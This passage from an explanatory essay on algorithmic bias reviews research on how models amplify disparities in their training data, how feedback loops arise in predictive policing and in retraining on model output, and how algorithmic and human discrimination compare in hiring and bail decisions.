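- Objects can be classified successfully but people cannot, so developers should leave people out or find ways to classify them that respect their worth.

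The other two rule out a full solution. According to one, every division of people into groups exerts power, so a longer list of genders would too. According to the other, turning people into data strips away context and reduces qualities to quantities, and no amount of extra data can undo that.

Brown concludes that Crawford leans towards the argument from power, but he does not think she holds to it consistently. She asks who gets to choose the categories, which matters only if some people would choose better than others. Her public statements are also mixed. *Excavating AI* says that deleting offensive terms is no easy fix. In a statement printed by The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen doubted that "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper issues, but they applauded the ImageNet team for taking a first step.

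The disagreement depends partly on what would count as a solution. Brown asks whether categories could ever represent reality fairly and neutrally. Even the corrected health score fails that standard, because somebody still had to decide what counts as need, but it removed most of the measured disparity. In later work, Crawford and Luccioni also allow for partial remedies. They reject labelling people's identity from images without their consent, but see a first step in Casual Conversations, a dataset whose paid participants agreed to take part and stated their own age and gender.

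## When a model exaggerates the pattern in its data

A trained model may widen a disparity even when its developer has chosen sound data, a sensible target and defensible categories. In the simplest case, this happens because exaggerating the pattern in the data makes the model's answers more accurate.

### Choosing the likelier label

Suppose 66 of every 100 training pictures of cooking show women and 34 show men. A model must label the cook in each of 100 new pictures, which have the same split, as a woman or a man, but nothing in the pictures indicates which. If it always chooses the likelier label, it calls all 100 cooks women and gets 66 right. If it picks labels at random in the training proportions, it reproduces the split of 66 to 34 but gets only about 55 right (0.66 × 66 + 0.34 × 34). Developers usually train for accuracy, which favours the first strategy. If they then trained another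 model on the resulting labels, its training data would contain no male cooks.

Clues reduce the exaggeration. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out by how much in an idealised case, where the evidence for each label follows a bell curve:

share given the commoner label = 1 − (1 − *p*) × Φ(β + *D*/2) − *p* × Φ(β − *D*/2), where β = −ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) / *D*

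Here *p* is the true share of the commoner label, *D* is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. For the cooking pictures, the formula gives these results:

| Strength of the clues (*D*) | Cooks labelled as women | Labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no clue) | 100% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 67% |
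| 1 | 77% | 73% |
| 2 | 69% | 85% |

No other rule is more accurate in this setting, so a developer who removes the excess has to accept more errors. If half the cooks were women and half were men, there would be no excess to remove.

### Measuring amplification

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, found this kind of exaggeration in working image models and proposed a way to measure it. They used two datasets, imSitu, which labels activities, and MS-COCO, which labels objects. Their models had to predict the activity or objects in a picture together with the gender of the person. For each activity, they calculated a bias score:

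bias(cooking, woman) = pictures of women cooking / pictures of women or men cooking

Amplification is a gender's share of the people doing an activity in the model's predictions minus its share in the training data. In the imSitu dataset, women made up 66 percent of the people cooking in the training pictures and 84 percent in the model's predictions for new pictures, so the amplification was 18 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues averaged this difference over every pairing of an activity with the gender that had more than half of its training pictures.

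The average amplification was 5.0 points for activities and 3.6 for objects. Where one gender had at least 70 percent of the training pictures, it was 7.2 points for activities and 8.1 for objects. Only 46 percent of the activities showed any amplification. Zhao and colleagues also adjusted the predictions toward the training proportions, which cut the average amplification by 40.5 percent for activities and 47.5 percent for objects. Matching those proportions completely would still have left women as 66 percent of the cooks.

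This metric can record amplification as a reduction in bias. In MS-COCO, men are 56 percent of the people pictured with ovens, so the metric treats ovens as associated with men. But the dataset contains about 2.5 times as many men as women, so men are under-represented in the oven pictures. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) showed that the model labelled even fewer of these people as men. This strengthened the link between women and ovens, but the metric recorded a 10-point fall in bias.

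The metric also combines two different errors. A person's gender can affect which objects the model detects, and an object can affect which gender it assigns. Wang and Russakovsky measure these separately:

- **Group to task:** the share of men's pictures in which the model detects a keyboard, minus the share that contain one.
- **Task to group:** the share of people in keyboard pictures whom the model labels as men, minus the share who are men.

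The calculation reverses the sign when a group and an object appear together less often than expected by chance, and averages the results over all group-object pairs.

Men were 70 percent of the people in pictures with keyboards, but 83 percent in the model's keyboard predictions. The model actually detected keyboards too rarely in men's pictures, finding them in 0.20 percent when 0.32 percent contained one. The problem was in the gender labels, since the model labeled 78 percent of the people in keyboard pictures as men. Retraining the keyboard detector would therefore have repaired the wrong part. A developer who didn't need gender labels could have dropped them.

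Most of the average amplification for objects came from one setting, the cut-off for labelling someone a man. The model labelled 75.6 percent of people as men, but only 71.2 percent were. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the cut-off until the overall share was right, Zhao and colleagues' measure fell from 4.0 points to 0.1. The original correction had reduced it only to 2.1.

A system can be unfair without amplifying the pattern in its data. Wang and Russakovsky compared COMPAS's risk predictions with records of who went on to reoffend, and found almost no amplification at nearly all cut-offs. But at every realistic cut-off, the two racial groups they examined had very different rates of false alarms, meaning people rated high-risk who did not reoffend. Predictions that matched the records would also preserve any bias in the arrests behind them.

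### Weak clues that add up

Developers can remove some of the exaggeration without losing accuracy. Most models learn by gradient descent, which adjusts their weights in small steps to reduce errors. Leino and colleagues found that models trained this way rely too much on weak clues when training examples are scarce. If most of the weak clues point towards the same label, together they can outweigh a strong clue that points the other way.

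To test this, the researchers generated data with two equally common classes. Each class had one strong clue, and the first class also had 1,000 weak ones. The trained model chose the first class about 74 percent of the time. The data had no majority class that could explain this excess. In related simulations, the excess shrank as the researchers added training examples.

They then removed weak clues from models trained on real data. One network predicted whether a celebrity's photograph had the label "attractive", and chose the more common answer 7.7 points too often. Removing the weak clues cut the excess to 0.2 points and raised accuracy from 79.6 to 79.9 percent. The method worked less well on a medical dataset called Colon, where the excess fell only from 23.1 to 22.6 points.

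### When the group is easier to recognise than the answer

A model can also exaggerate a pattern because a person's group is easier to detect than what the model is supposed to predict. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, tested this with artificial groups. They randomly divided the categories of standard image datasets into a positive and a negative class, then created the groups by inverting some pictures, like photographic negatives. In one experiment, they inverted 20 percent of the positive pictures and 80 percent of the negative ones. Inversion is unrelated to what a picture shows, but it is easy to detect, and a model that used it alone would predict the class correctly 80 percent of the time.

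The network exaggerated the association most early in training. It soon became accurate on pictures that fitted the pattern, but did badly on the exceptions until it had learned more about the pictures' content. Hall and colleagues then swapped the two tasks, so that the network had to predict inversion and the content defined the group. This time its early predictions understated the association.

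In another experiment, the researchers blended two photographs into one. The first determined the image's class and the second determined its group. When the group photograph was faint, the network understated the association between group and class. It began to exaggerate that association as the group photograph became more visible than the class photograph.

They also varied the size of the network and the amount of data:

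- **Network size:** Amplification was lowest at a middling size. Hall and colleagues suggest that small networks depend on the group because they cannot extract subtler clues, while large ones can extract both and use the group to become more confident. Among the larger networks, amplification rose together with overconfidence.
- **Amount of data:** Amplification was lowest with very small and very large training sets. A network with very little data may not learn the association at all, so it has nothing to exaggerate. Adding some data to a tiny set can therefore make amplification worse before more data makes it better.

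The settings that gave the highest accuracy did not always give the least amplification. For weight decay, a common technique that keeps a network's weights small during training, the level that minimised amplification was almost three times the level that maximised accuracy.

These experiments covered only images with two classes and two groups, so we cannot use them to predict the size of the effect in lending or hiring. But the same condition could easily arise there, since it can be easier to infer an applicant's likely race from the name of a college than to predict from a short credit file whether the applicant will repay.

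### Captions, prompts and settings in image generation

Some apparent amplification in image generators comes from how researchers compare generated pictures with training pictures. Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, learned from captioned pictures in LAION, a public dataset. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) gave Stable Diffusion short prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" and compared the results with training pictures whose captions named the same occupation. Women appeared in 25 percent of the training pictures of engineers but only 10 percent of the generated ones.

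The training captions, however, often mentioned gender, unlike the prompts. People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions mentioned gender for 68 percent of the pictures of female mechanics, compared with 30 percent of the pictures of male mechanics. Among pictures of engineers with captions that didn't mention gender, about 10 percent showed women, the same share as in the generated images.

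Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison for 62 occupations, making the captions and prompts more alike in several ways. They measured how much further the generated pictures were from an even split between women and men than the training pictures were.

| Texts compared | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Short prompts and all captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
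| Short prompts and captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Short prompts and the most similar captions | 6.76 |
| Short prompts and the most similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is low partly because many of the captions specified a gender. Among captions that did not, the figure was 2.05 points. The model therefore came close to reproducing the disparity in its data for a given kind of text, and most of the original 12.57 points came from comparing different kinds of text.

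This explains the disparity, but it does not change what users see. Few people write prompts like stock photo captions, so short prompts for an engineer will still produce a lower share of women than the training pictures of engineers contain.

The settings used to generate a picture can also affect whether a model exaggerates the pattern in its data. A diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a picture emerges. A setting called the guidance scale controls how strongly the prompt influences each step. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) varied the guidance scale and the number of steps without retraining the models. One model had learned from faces in which almost all the young people were women and almost all the old people were men. With weak guidance and few steps, its pictures followed this pattern less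 often than the training data did. With strong guidance, they followed it more often than the training data did, probably because strong guidance favours typical examples of whatever the user asks for.

The same trained model can therefore reduce or amplify a disparity, depending on its settings. When Stable Diffusion generated portraits of lawyers, the share that fitted the male stereotype ranged from 94.9 to 98.7 percent as the number of steps changed. Roos and colleagues do not call this amplification, because they had no reliable figure for lawyers in the training data. They also caution that some earlier studies found "amplification" by comparing generated pictures with real-world statistics, a comparison that cannot show whether the model or its data was responsible.

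### The real world as the baseline

Wang and Russakovsky used FitBERT, a language model that fills in missing words, to choose pronouns for people in various occupations, and compared the results with three baselines. The model's choices amplified the association between gender and occupation by 13.7 points compared with an equal use of "he" and "she", and by 3.7 points compared with Wikipedia, which was part of the underlying model's training text. They reduced the association by 12.5 points compared with US labour statistics.

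Age provides a baseline because, according to the US census, women and men in the workforce do not differ systematically in age. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examined nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and found that women appeared younger than men on every platform. In the datasets that recorded celebrities' true ages, women were on average 6.5 years younger than men on IMDb, 5.35 years younger in Google Images and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia. The gap therefore cannot be due only to people misjudging women's ages.

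Celebrities are not typical workers, so the researchers also matched 867 categories of people in Google Images to census occupations. They had no census figures for age by gender within each occupation, so they compared averages for five broad industries. In sales, management and natural resources, the age gap was larger in Google Images than in any census year from 2019 to 2023. In sales, services and production, women were older than men on average in every census year, but Google Images showed the men as older. The comparison is rough because the image averages gave each occupation equal weight, regardless of how many people work in it.

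Men were more likely to look older than women in pictures of high-status and well-paid jobs, but the correlations were weak, around 0.1. Language models had learned a similar association from text. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, categories of people more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with old age, with a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 categories. Eight other models showed the same pattern.

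### Google Images and people's beliefs

In November 2023, 459 Americans took part in an experiment on whether such pictures change what people believe. Some searched Google Images for an occupation, uploaded a picture and estimated the average age of people in that job. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples, before making the same estimates. Each participant made estimates for 22 occupations.

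Participants who uploaded a picture of a woman put the average age 1.75 years lower than the control group did, and those who uploaded a picture of a man put it 0.64 years higher. The control group was already biased, giving ages 2.15 years lower for jobs its members thought of as women's, after adjustment for the occupation and the participant. The gap was 0.84 years wider among people who had searched for pictures of the job.

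Guilbeault and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to search for pictures of occupations, but those participants chose the pictures themselves. Someone who already imagined workers in a job as young and female may have picked a picture to match. The evidence on hiring is also less direct. The control group preferred younger recruits for jobs associated with women and older ones for jobs associated with men, with a correlation of 0.58, but these participants had not searched for pictures of the jobs. The correlation therefore cannot show that searching changed anyone's preferences.

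### ChatGPT's résumés

In a third test, in June 2024, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small model then available in ChatGPT, to write 34,560 résumés for applicants to 54 occupations. They used 16 female and 16 male names chosen to suggest similar ages and ethnic backgrounds. On average, applicants with female names were 1.6 years younger than those with male names, had graduated 1.3 years more recently, and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience. When the prompt gave no name and ChatGPT chose the applicant's gender, women were again younger, by 1.3 years.

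The researchers then had ChatGPT score the résumés from 1 to 100. It gave higher scores to older applicants, and age helped men more than women. Older men got the highest scores, but young women scored above young men. The differences were small, with fitted scores between about 94 and 98, but they could still matter to an employer who interviews only the top scorers.

Guilbeault and colleagues conclude that both Google Images and ChatGPT amplify age-related gender bias. For Google, the experiment supports this if amplification is measured against what people believed without seeing the pictures. It does not show that Google's results are more skewed than the pictures on the web. Showing that would require comparing the results with the pages Google searches.

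Nobody outside OpenAI can compare ChatGPT's output with its training data, which is not public. The gap of 1.6 years is smaller than the gaps in the celebrity datasets. If the training data resembled those datasets, ChatGPT would have reduced the disparity, but fictional job applicants and film stars are too different for this comparison to show whether it did.

The case for amplification is stronger when the baseline is the real world, because the résumés show a general age gap that the census does not. But the census figures cover the whole workforce, while the résumés cover only 54 occupations. The study also gives no real-world figure for experience, so the 0.92-year difference could be larger or smaller than the difference among actual applicants.

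In some passages, Guilbeault and colleagues use "amplify" to mean that a system spreads a bias to more people. ChatGPT could do this without making the bias stronger, since more than 400 million people a week were using it in early 2025. GPT-4o mini is now an old model, so its results may not apply to current systems.

A more recent paper, *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, 2026), found a different pattern in OLMo 3, a fully open language model. Gadhia asked versions of the model to write stories about people with a given occupation and education. When the prompt didn't specify gender, the model made more of the characters women than US labour statistics would predict, except in heavily male-dominated occupations. A modest shift towards women makes the gender gap in the stories smaller than the real one in a job where 60 percent of workers are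 men, but larger in a job where 80 percent are women.

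## How deployed systems spread and feed back their own disparities

A disparity can also grow after a developer releases a system. The system's decisions shape the records used to train the next version, the people who use it may adopt its judgements, and many institutions may rely on the same product.

### Patrols that create their own evidence

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. Some of those records come from residents who call the police, but others exist only because an officer was there to see an incident. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used one such program, PredPol, to look for drug crime. PredPol raises its prediction for an area after a recent crime there. In the simulation, the program kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions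 moved far from the estimated rates of drug crime.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained this result with a model that uses an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball represents a recorded crime in district A, and each black ball represents one in district B. Every day, police draw a ball at random and patrol the matching district. If they find a crime, they return the ball and add another of the same colour. If they find nothing, they only return the ball.

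For the two districts described earlier, with equal crime but 40 arrests in A and 20 in B, the urn starts with 40 red balls and 20 black ones. On average, two-thirds of the patrols go to A, so two-thirds of the new balls are red, and the red share stays at two-thirds however long the process runs. The model reproduces the disparity in the old records, and the new data don't correct it. Single runs can drift far from this average. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, for example, every long-run split is equally likely.

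If the districts differ in crime, the model amplifies the difference. Suppose officers find a crime on 40 percent of patrols in A and 60 percent in B, so a fair allocation would send 60 percent of patrols to B. Each district starts with ten records, and police divide 100 patrols per round in proportion to each district's records so far. The table shows the results if every round goes exactly as expected.

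| After round | B's share of records | B's share with the correction described below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 57% | 56% |
| 2 | 61% | 57% |
| 3 | 64% | 58% |
| 5 | 68% | 59% |
| 10 | 73% | 59% |

Without the correction, B's share passes 60 percent in the second round, reaches 90 percent after roughly 300 rounds, and eventually approaches 100 percent. Ensign and colleagues prove that any difference in crime, even 10 percent against 11 percent, has this effect in the very long run. With rates that close and ten starting records each, a typical run would need billions of recorded crimes before B had 90 percent of them.

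The process is faster if the software discards old records, because each new record then carries more weight. In a simulation with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data, about 1 percent of the balls in the urn were removed every day. The estimated crime rates in two of the districts justified splitting patrols 57 to 43. Over 1,000 simulated days, the split moved towards sending every patrol to the district with the higher estimated rate.

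Without changing the software, police can correct for this with a filter that discards more of the crimes officers find in heavily patrolled districts. If 90 percent of patrols go to A, police leave out 90 percent of the crimes they discover there and 10 percent of those they discover in B. In the first round of the table, each district gets half the patrols, so police keep 10 of the 20 crimes found in A and 15 of the 30 found in B. New records then arrive in proportion to crime, and the old imbalance fades. When Ensign and colleagues tried the filter on PredPol, the predictions fluctuated around the correct ratio. Crimes reported by residents don't depend on patrols, so they don't need the filter. Including them made the runaway milder but did not stop it.

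The filter corrects for where officers go but not for what they do there. If officers in one district record minor offences that officers in the other ignore, the filtered data will still overstate crime in the first. Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution may fail when records do not track the true crime rate. Their results also come from simulations, so they do not measure how much any police force's software has amplified a disparity.

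### Retraining on a model's own output

Models can also produce labels used to train later models. Suppose people post photographs online and tag some by hand and others with a model. A developer later collects the photographs and tags to train a new model. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when this process stays stable.

Each round adds *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the current model. If a newly trained model never exaggerates the bias in its own training data by more than δ, then, after any number of rounds:

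total amplification ≤ δ × (*m* + *k*) / *m*

The excess bias reaches its limit when dilution by human labels offsets what training adds. If the model's excess bias is *x*, the human labels dilute it in the training data to *x* × *k*/(*m* + *k*). Training then adds at most δ, so at the limit *x* = *x* × *k*/(*m* + *k*) + δ, which gives the formula. If δ is 2 percentage points, the excess cannot pass 10 points when models label 80 percent of the new data, or 4 points when they label half.

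In one test, half of the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds of retraining, the share that the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when 80 percent of the labels came from the model, and by 0.3 points when 50 percent did. The model also became more accurate because it had more data.

The second test used imSitu, the dataset of activities in which Zhao and colleagues had measured amplification. Taori and Hashimoto selected the activities in which 60 to 80 percent of the people were women. Women made up 70 percent on average, but the first model labelled 90 percent of the people as women. After 16 rounds, that figure was 97 percent when the model labelled most of the new data and 95 percent when it labelled half. Over the same rounds, the labels for activities dominated by men shifted towards men. The initial error of 20 points puts the formula's limit above 100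 percent even when people label half of the new data, so the limit is no use here.

Models that always choose the most likely answer are the least stable, for the reason the cooking pictures illustrated. Taori and Hashimoto compared two ways of generating text with GPT-2 and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. When the model chose words at random according to their probabilities, the average number of quotation marks per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable continuation, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which was more than the formula predicted. About 23 percent of the original texts were toxic, but the toxic share of texts generated by the search method fell from 14.5 to 11.5 percent. Feedback can therefore push a trait below its level in human data as well as above it.

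### Generated pictures as training data

In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when generated pictures replace real ones in training data. They took two datasets of captioned photographs and replaced 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of the photographs with pictures that Stable Diffusion made from the same captions. They then trained new models on each version.

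The results were mixed. One model had to find the picture that matched a caption. As the share of generated pictures rose, its performance gap widened between age groups, narrowed between women and men on one of the two datasets, and did not change between lighter and darker skin. About half of the comparisons for this model showed no clear trend. Chen and colleagues also trained two models to write captions and measured how much more their captions revealed about a person's skin tone than human captions did. For one model the measure rose from 1.1 to 3.1, while for the other it was 2.2 both with only real pictures and with only generated ones.

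Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons why bias did not rise everywhere. The original photographs were already unbalanced, so the generated pictures may have had similar biases. One dataset, for example, had 9,873 validation images of people with lighter skin and 1,096 of people with darker skin. Stable Diffusion also tended to blur faces in groups, which may have made gender and age harder for the new models to detect. Better image generators could remove this accidental benefit.

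Using captions as prompts probably also mattered, because Seshadri and colleagues had found much less amplification with captions than with short prompts. Pictures that users post online come from their own prompts, so they could be more skewed than the ones in this test. The experiment also covered only one round of replacing pictures, and its larger dataset had fewer than 3 million images.

### People who learn from a biased system

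Taori and Hashimoto's formula assumes that the model does not affect the people who supply new labels. But people often follow a system's advice. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring experiment in which participants using a racially biased AI system chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 percent of the time. Without AI, participants chose candidates from each group equally often. However, following a recommendation does not prove that someone's own judgement has changed.

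In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) separated the two by recording each person's answer before showing them the system's. They first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers did so 65 percent of the time.

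The network exaggerated the bias because its training labels were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels and switched 3 percent of them to "more sad", its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same 3-point bias, it classified every set as "more sad".

Another 50 people then did the task 300 times. In each round they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Before they saw any of the network's answers, they had called 49.9 percent of the sets sad. Their initial answer in each round became steadily more biased as they worked with the network. Three other groups of 50 saw answers from people or were misinformed about where the answers came from.

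| Source of the answers | What participants were told | "More sad" in the first block of trials | "More sad" in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| Network | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| Other people | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| Other people | Another person | No significant change over time | (average 51.5%) |

The network's stronger bias and the label "AI" therefore both contributed. Participants who disagreed with the network changed their answer 33 percent of the time if they knew it was AI, and 17 percent if they thought it was a person.

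A second experiment showed that people can learn accuracy in the same way. Its 120 participants estimated what percentage of a set of moving dots went to the right. A system that overestimated by about 25 points raised participants' average error in that direction from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An accurate system cut the average size of their errors from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Relative to participants' starting points, the two systems had equally large effects, but participants believed the biased one had influenced them less.

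Glickman and Sharot also asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85 percent of the results showed White men. Participants chose which of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32.4 percent of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.2 percent afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the share went from 28.4 to 27.3 percent.

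Follow-up experiments by Glickman and Sharot gave similar results for the dots and the financial managers. No independent team appears to have repeated the studies directly, but Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in four experiments with 782 people, reported in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*. Recommendations based on gender stereotypes, built from text by GPT-3.5, made participants' first impressions more stereotyped than at the start. Recommendations that contradicted the stereotypes reversed the original bias.

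No one knows how long such changes last. Glickman and Sharot did not train a new network on the answers of people influenced by the first one, so they tested the parts of a feedback loop without completing it. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* goes further and says that biases compound from one generation of models to the next. That could happen if people's altered judgements make up much of the new training data, but Chen and colleagues' mixed results show that it is not inevitable.

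### One vendor and 156 employers

A system can also do more harm without becoming more biased, if many institutions use it. A rejected applicant can usually try another employer, but that helps less if the next employer uses similar screening software.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues studied this in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), using data from pymetrics, which screens job applicants through online games. The data cover 3.4 million people who sent 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The games measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. The model recommended applicants who scored at least 0.5. On average, 58 percent of applicants met this threshold, and employers were unlikely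 to consider the rest.

The researchers measured adverse impact using the standard of US employment regulators. A group suffers adverse impact if its selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, and the difference is statistically significant. For example, if a model recommends 60 percent of White applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

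Across all positions together, pymetrics recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, which meets the standard. But a pooled figure can hide large differences between jobs. If a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, its overall rates for men and women could still be equal. Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately:

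- **Positions:** 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, or 10.6 percent, had an adverse impact on Black applicants. Before a correction for running so many tests, the number was 136.
- **Applications:** 25.9 percent of Black applicants' applications went to those 82 positions.
- **People:** 30.7 percent of Black applicants applied to at least one of them.

If the models for these positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have passed. These disparities arose even though the games include no questions about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. A model that passes a test on the vendor's own sample may still treat groups differently when a job's applicants differ from that sample.

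The same people were also rejected repeatedly. Among those who applied to four positions, 10 percent received no recommendation. If every position had independently rejected 42 percent of applicants, only about 3 percent would have been rejected from all four. The excess remained when the researchers allowed for differences in how selective the positions were. Of the 522 people who applied to ten positions, about 20 (4 percent) were rejected every time.

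Part of the explanation is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so one poor session could affect many applications. Forty-two models also served more than one employer, so an applicant to two employers that used the same model got the same score from both.

Bommasani and colleagues compared these results with an earlier study that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that study, repeated rejection was about as common as it would be if the companies had decided independently. The comparison does not prove that the shared vendor caused the excess at pymetrics, because the invented applications were designed to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Separate employers who judged ability accurately would also tend to reject the same people. The researchers had no independent measure of ability and did not know whom the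 employers hired.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) disputes that a shared algorithm must exclude the same people everywhere. If firms take turns hiring their top-ranked candidate, the second firm chooses from a pool without the first firm's hire, so a candidate the first firm rejected can now rank first. This argument works for rankings but is weaker for a fixed cut-off like the one in the pymetrics data, because a person who scores 0.4 stays below a cut-off of 0.5 no matter whom other firms have hired.

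In practice, few people would fail every model. When the researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant passed at least 52. But people do not apply for every job. In a simulation where they applied to a realistic range of positions, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1 percent. If the models' decisions had been independent of one another, ten would have been enough.

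About 60 percent of applicants did not report their race, which left many positions with too few people to test for adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues think their count of adverse impact is too low as a result.

The data concern games and end in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, so they cannot show how often employers that now use language models to read CVs reject the same people. Different vendors may build on the same language model, so applicants could meet the same errors in several products. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) warned of this risk and noted that a shared algorithm can make hiring worse overall even if it is more accurate for each employer alone.

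## Whether algorithms discriminate more than human decision makers

An employer that drops a biased screening tool still has to choose among its applicants, and usually asks recruiters to do it. Recruiters, loan officers and judges can discriminate too. For an institution deciding whether to adopt an algorithm, the relevant comparison is therefore often with the decisions people would otherwise make.

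A gap in those decisions alone does not measure discrimination. If judges release a smaller share of Black defendants than white defendants before trial, they may be treating equally risky people differently, or the two groups may differ in risk. Comparing defendants with similar criminal records does not solve this problem, because heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods can give Black defendants longer records for the same behaviour. A better test would compare defendants who would behave the same way if released, but nobody knows how the people judges kept in jail would have behaved.

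### Bail judges in New York

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) found a way around this problem in New York City. The law requires bail judges to release most defendants while limiting pretrial misconduct (failing to appear in court or getting arrested for a new crime). Within each court and period, judges are assigned to cases largely at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants.

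A judge who released everyone would reveal what share of each group commits misconduct. No judge does this, but the researchers could extrapolate from the lenient ones. Suppose judges who release 60 percent of Black defendants find that 20 percent of those they release commit misconduct, and judges who release 80 percent find that 30 percent do. If the trend continues, the figure for a judge who released everyone would be 40 percent. The same method might give 24 percent for white defendants. These invented numbers make it possible to work out how one judge treats people who pose the same risk:

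| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Would commit misconduct if released | 40 | 24 |
| Released | 80 | 90 |
| Released and commit misconduct | 24 | 18 |
| Release rate, those who would commit misconduct | 24 of 40 (60%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| Release rate, those who would not | 56 of 60 (93%) | 72 of 76 (95%) |

The judge's overall release rates differ by 10 points. The gap is 15 points among defendants who would commit misconduct and 1.4 points among those who would not. Since 32 percent of all defendants would commit misconduct, the average gap between equally risky people is 0.32 × 15 + 0.68 × 1.4 = 5.8 points. Arnold and colleagues call this average gap disparate impact, after a US legal doctrine under which a practice can be unlawful because of its effects, whatever its purpose. The rest of the 10 points reflects the difference in risk.

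In New York, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Disparate impact accounted for 4.2 points of this gap, or 62 percent, by the most conservative estimate. Adjusting for charges and criminal histories as well reduced the 4.2 points to 3.5, so such adjustments can hide part of the disparity. An estimated 87 percent of the judges treated equally risky Black and white defendants differently. Racial bias and statistical discrimination both contributed to this difference. In statistical discrimination, a judge uses the average risk of a defendant's group to assess the individual, much as the lender in Blattner and Nelson's model did.

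These estimates do not correct for discrimination elsewhere in the system. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the method counts the extra arrests as a real difference in risk.

### An algorithm for the same cases

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, applied a similar method to an algorithm they had built, using data on 595,186 New York cases and 268 judges. The algorithm predicted misconduct from the current charge and the defendant's criminal history, without information about race, ethnicity or gender. They trained it on defendants whom judges had released, then set its cut-off so that it would release 73 percent of all defendants, the same share as the judges.

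| White release rate minus Black release rate | Judges | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 6.8 points | 10.4 points |
| Defendants with the same misconduct potential | 4.2 points | 7.9 points |
| Second figure as a share of the first | 62% | 76% |

The two figures do not give a simple ranking of algorithms and people, although the algorithm's disparity looks almost twice as large as the judges'. The judges' figure reflects real decisions, but no court used this algorithm, and judges might have overruled some of its recommendations. The judges' figure is also a deliberately cautious estimate, and the algorithm's comes from one model. A simpler model, inspired by a widely used risk assessment tool, had a disparity of 6.7 points.

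Whether an algorithm discriminates more than a human decision maker depends largely on its inputs. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) found that Black defendants were more likely to have a previous felony conviction than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. A model that counts convictions therefore tends to give Black defendants higher risk scores. The researchers also built an algorithm with corrected inputs, and it did not have this disparity.

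The ranking could also depend on which mistakes matter most. The 2021 estimates imply that the first algorithm would release 65 percent of white defendants who would commit misconduct, but only 49 percent of such Black defendants. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the racial gap in release rates was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Someone concerned only about jailing this second group might therefore see little discrimination. Arnold and colleagues define discrimination more broadly, also counting leniency that favors white defendants.

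Even so, the estimates give no reason to expect that the algorithm would have narrowed the racial gap if the city's release rate had stayed the same.

### Using accuracy to jail fewer people

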